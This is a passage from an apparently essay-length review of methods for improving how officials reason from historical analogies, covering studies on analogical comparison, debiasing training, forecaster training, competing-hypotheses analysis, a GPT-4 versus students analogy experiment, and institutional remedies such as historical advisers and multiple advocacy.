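Neustadt and May's page and Green and Armstrong's lists of cases help only officials who fill them in. The studio head whom Lovallo approached refused to try such a method. Other reformers want to train officials before a crisis or change who and what advises them during one.

### Comparing two cases before facing a third

People usually remember a past case because its characters or setting resemble the present, as Gentner's students did with the hawk and the hunter. In one exercise meant to correct this, learners read two cases that look different but share a pattern of cause and effect, and write down what the cases have in common. Because this description leaves out the details that differ, a third case with the same pattern should match it more easily.

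In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) found that business school students who drew an analogy between two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the cases' strategy in their own negotiation as students who received the same cases separately.

Gentner and colleagues later repeated the exercise with 124 management consultants, who averaged about 15 years of work experience. The strategy was a contingent contract, an agreement whose terms depend on a future event that the two sides disagree about. If a seller expects a shop's sales to double and the buyer doubts it, they can tie the price to next year's sales. Everyone read two examples. Half the consultants compared them, and the other half described each one in turn. All of them then tried to recall a similar deal, preferably from their own experience, and negotiated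 in pairs over a new problem that such a contract would solve.

| | Compared the two cases | Described each separately |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the principle fully | 44 of 64 | 24 of 60 |
| Recalled a deal that fully fitted it | 35 of 64 | 21 of 60 |
| Used it in the negotiation | 59% of 32 pairs | 33% of 30 pairs |

The second row is the most relevant to historical analogies, because the comparison helped people recall cases that shared a cause with the examples. With only 62 pairs, the true gain in the negotiation could be anywhere from about 2 to 50 percentage points. The negotiation came straight after the training, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

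Studying cases one at a time may teach very little. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003), teams that studied cases this way performed no better than teams with no training. A course for diplomats that covers Munich one week and Korea the next could have the same weakness unless it requires students to compare the two.

The designer of such a course also has to know which causal pattern the cases share. The negotiation researchers knew because they wrote the cases. A teacher who paired Munich with Japan's seizure of Manchuria would probably make students better at spotting aggressors who keep going, and perhaps worse at spotting those who stop. The exercise also doesn't suit every subject. Rattley found in the doctoral thesis *Promoting the transfer of domain principle knowledge through brief example training* that several kinds of short training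 with examples helped negotiators, but found little support for using such training to make people notice ethical issues.

### An hour of training against bias

Early attempts to train people out of cognitive biases mostly disappointed psychologists. After the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services paid for new attempts. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested 30-minute videos and computer games lasting about an hour. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbor and decides which evidence to look for. After each level, the game shows players how biased their choices were and gives them practice questions.

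The first game and video dealt with the belief that one is less biased than other people, the habit of explaining behavior by character while overlooking circumstances, and confirmation bias. The second pair dealt with representativeness and two other biases. Participants took tests before the training, right after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later.

| Training | Fall in bias score straight after | Fall 8 or 12 weeks later |
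|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

For confirmation bias alone, the game's effect was 1.1 standard deviations at first and 0.6 two months later. The game also reduced forms of the bias that it had not covered. But the experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. About a fifth of the participants did not finish the last test.

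*Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) provides a better indication that the training matters outside the laboratory. In the study, 290 graduate students in three professional programs received the training. Before or after it, they also solved a business case modeled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, without knowing that the case was part of a study. Before the real launch in 1986, engineers had looked at earlier flights with damaged seals and seen no clear link to cold weather. They would have seen one if they had included the flights without damage, all of which took place on warmer days. Students who had the training before the case were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution, the one that confirmed the favored hypothesis, than students who had it afterward.

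Reasoning from Munich alone is the same mistake, and nobody seems to have tested whether the game prompts people to look for concessions that did not lead to war. The students' careers also did not depend on their answers, unlike those of Ford's aides in 1976.

### Training forecasters

The Good Judgment Project was a team of forecasters that competed in four tournaments run for the American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Each year participants could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the project randomly assigned people to a training module of less than an hour or to no training. Among other things, the module taught them to begin with a plausible reference class.

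The tournaments measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities someone gave and what happened:

Brier score = (p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gives the event, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to an event that happens scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5.

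Trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 percent better than untrained ones in every tournament over four years. The gain on any single question is small. Cutting a score of 0.18 by a tenth is like giving an event that happens a 71.5 percent chance instead of 70. But the training is cheap, the gain was consistent, and the questions were real ones about world politics, so this is the best evidence that training improves judgment in anything like a foreign ministry's work. It does not show how much of the gain came from teaching reference classes, because the module taught several principles at once. The participants were also volunteers who forecast events and did not choose policies.

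Chang and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the training with the 2002 American estimate that Iraq almost certainly had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, about 13 percent of all countries and 17 percent of those in the Middle East had such weapons. An analyst who started from these rates would have wanted strong evidence before being nearly certain. But an analyst could reply that Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and so belonged to a smaller group of countries with a higher rate.

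### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long taught the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. She favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, checks how much her conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and lists future events that would change it. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the hypotheses might have included "Khrushchev is another Hitler" and "Khrushchev is as afraid of war as we are."

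Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran one of the few randomized trials with working analysts. Half of the 50 trainees, all from a British intelligence organization, first took a half-day course in the technique. All 50 then judged which of four invented tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 traits, such as the language he spoke, was in each tribe. From these figures, the most likely answer is the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent.

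| | Used the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' population shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own workings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The technique made analysts check their assumptions but did not help them get the answer right more often. Judging by the second row, one reason may be that the technique has no step for base rates, such as a tribe's share of the population, which are the sort of information a reference class supplies.

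Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule to count just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most weighed the evidence for and against, which is arguably more sensible. The trial therefore shows what happens when agencies teach the technique, and analysts who followed it strictly might do better or worse. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave for the four tribes. Those who used the technique were slightly less accurate, and their figures were less coherent, meaning that they departed further from rules such as the requirement that the chances of all the possibilities add up to 100 percent. Correcting the figures to follow that rule and averaging several analysts' estimates improved accuracy considerably. A later experiment,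 *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), also found no support for the claim that the technique improves probability judgments.

### People and GPT-4

Software might help at the first step, recall, because a language model has been trained on far more history than any official has read. That does not mean it can also discard bad matches. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) compared 199 business students with 60 separate runs of the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 available in September 2024.

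All participants read two stories. In one, Gick and Holyoak's tumor problem, a doctor destroys a tumor by aiming several weak beams at it from different directions. In the other, shipwrecked sailors credit dolphins with pushing them to shore, until biologists discover that dolphins push swimmers in all directions and only those pushed toward shore survive to report it. Each participant then got one of two business problems. In the first, a factory needs more supplies than either the local roads or the railway can carry, and the solution is to split them among several routes, as the doctor split the beams. In the second, a company finds that employees who completed a voluntary course became 23 percent more productive, makes the course compulsory, and sees productivity fall by 8 percent. The trial had missed the employees who found the course useless and dropped out, just as the sailors' reports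 missed those who drowned.

After a first attempt, participants learned that they could use one of the stories. The table shows how often they then reported using a story, with both problems combined.

| | Story that fitted the problem | Story that did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Students | 30 of 92 | 12 of 92 |

The students erred mainly by missing stories that fit, while GPT-4 erred mainly by accepting stories that didn't. GPT-4 used all of the fitting stories (100 percent recall), but only 51 percent of the stories it used did fit (its precision). The students used 33 percent of the fitting stories, and 71 percent of the stories they used did fit. Surface resemblance caused most of GPT-4's bad matches. One answer to the factory problem drew on the dolphin story to suggest carrying goods by underwater drone. When students went wrong, they more often carried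 over the wrong causal lesson.

GPT-4 nonetheless solved the problems far more often than the students did. With the hint, all 30 of its answers used the right causal idea, compared with 21 of the students' 92. It could solve a problem without being able to identify which story the solution resembled.

Puranam and colleagues recommend that software propose analogies and people screen them, but their results support this only weakly. Reporting both stories every time would also give a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent, so GPT-4's scores are not evidence of skill at retrieval. The experiment never asked GPT-4 to find a case it had not been given. The students, with both stories in front of them, rejected two-thirds of the good matches. If they had screened a longer list as strictly, they would have discarded most of its good cases. Puranam and colleagues did not test people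 and software working together.

They also suggest letting each side work alone and then comparing the results. This fits the evidence better, since the two made different mistakes. Which mistake matters more depends on the decision: missing a precedent may be the greater danger in the first hours of a crisis, but a false precedent is more dangerous before an irreversible step.

Models have become much more capable since September 2024, so GPT-4's error rates are a poor guide to current software. Even a model that matches cases better may well suggest Munich before Lithuania's seizure of Memel, because it was trained on writing that covers Munich far more often. An official can partly correct for this by asking for cases that ended differently and then checking the causes in writing.

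### Historians in government

In 2016 the political scientist Graham Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson proposed in The Atlantic that the president have a council of historical advisers. They modeled it on the Council of Economic Advisers, with a chair, two other members and a small staff. They complained that American leaders know too little history, as when George W. Bush invaded Iraq without seeming to grasp what the division between Sunni and Shia Muslims would mean. The council would start from a current problem and look for precedents. Allison and Ferguson pointed to Ben Bernanke, who had studied the Great Depression as an economist and was running the Federal Reserve when the financial crisis struck in 2008.

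Bernanke's example is good evidence for the value of knowing history but weaker evidence for using historians as advisers, because he made the decisions himself. No administration is known to have set up the council, so nobody knows how well it would work.

Some foreign ministries employ historians. The State Department's Office of the Historian mainly publishes the documentary record of American diplomacy, though it also prepares background studies for officials. The British Foreign Office appointed James Headlam-Morley as its historical adviser in 1920. In a memorandum early in 1925, he warned that a new partition of Poland or the dismemberment of Czechoslovakia would throw Europe into chaos, and that Britain could not stand aside. That year Britain guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium, but not those with Poland and Czechoslovakia. The memorandum looks better because of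 what happened later, and a fair judgment of his post would have to consider all the advice he gave.

Peter Beck's 2006 book on the Treasury and the Foreign Office is the nearest thing to an evaluation. From the late 1950s the Treasury employed people to write histories of past policies for officials to learn from. In 1962 the Foreign Office received a long study of how Britain had lost its oil refinery at Abadan, in Iran, eleven years earlier. Senior officials discussed the Abadan study seriously, but most of the histories had little visible effect on policy, and the Treasury closed its historical section in 1976.

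Advisers close to a leader can also be ignored. Arthur Schlesinger Jr. wrote to Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs landing to oppose it. Kennedy went ahead, and Schlesinger later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings.

Historians also disagree, which lets leaders choose among them. Before the Iraq War, Bernard Lewis, a prominent historian of the Middle East, encouraged Vice President Dick Cheney to think that overthrowing Saddam Hussein would go well. In November 2002 Charles Tripp, who had written a history of Iraq, was among the scholars who warned Prime Minister Tony Blair how hard the country would be to govern afterward. Each leader could have heard the opposite advice from someone equally qualified. Allison's best-known historical claim is that 12 of the 16 cases he counted in which a rising power challenged a ruling one ended in war. Critics dispute both his choice of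 cases and how he classified them.

This objection is less damaging to a modest version of the job. Historians who disagree about what Munich teaches mostly agree about what happened there, and they could tell an official which parts of his account of the source case are false. They could also assemble a list of cases quickly, as Kalev Sepp did for the American command in Iraq. A president would find it harder to get the lesson he wanted from a permanent staff than from historians he had picked as dinner guests.

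### Multiple advocacy and appointed critics

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a remedy that does not depend on having the right expert. Officials who favor different policies argue their cases in front of the president, and someone manages the debate to keep it fair. George wrote that this requires advocates with roughly equal access to information, staff and influence, a president who takes part and enforces the rules, and enough time to argue.

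George wanted the manager of the debate, usually the national security adviser, to stay out of the argument. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy managed the debate on Vietnam while also writing against Ball's French analogy. Ball had some of what George asked for, including time and a hearing, but he argued against the secretaries of state and defense with a small staff and no department of his own. Under George's rules, Bundy would have lent Ball analysts and made someone defend the Korean analogy against Ball's list of differences between Korea and Vietnam.

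I. M. Destler, another political scientist, replied to George in the same journal that the system has limits and drawbacks. Presidents have little time, and advocates represent departments that have their own interests. Debate also adds nothing if everyone starts from the same analogy, as they did at Blair House in June 1950.

The evidence on whether it works is thin. Roger Porter, who helped run President Ford's Economic Policy Board, described the board in 1980 as a successful example, but he was judging his own work. A 1987 study by Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth looked at 19 international crises that American presidents faced after the Second World War. The more faults they found in how a government made its decisions, such as failing to survey alternatives or reexamine a rejected option, the worse the outcome tended to be. This supports careful procedure in general, but the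 researchers identified the faults from histories written by people who knew how each crisis ended.

A leader who cannot arrange a full debate can appoint one person to object. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that decision-makers generally did better when they heard criticism of an expert's recommendation than when they heard only the recommendation. But a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than one told to disagree. This fits Thomson's complaint about Ball, that his colleagues could treat his real objections as a role he was playing.

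Israeli military intelligence failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973, and afterward it set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Israeli news outlets later reported that the head of this unit had warned several times in September 2023 that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. His superiors still believed that Hamas was deterred when it attacked on October 7.
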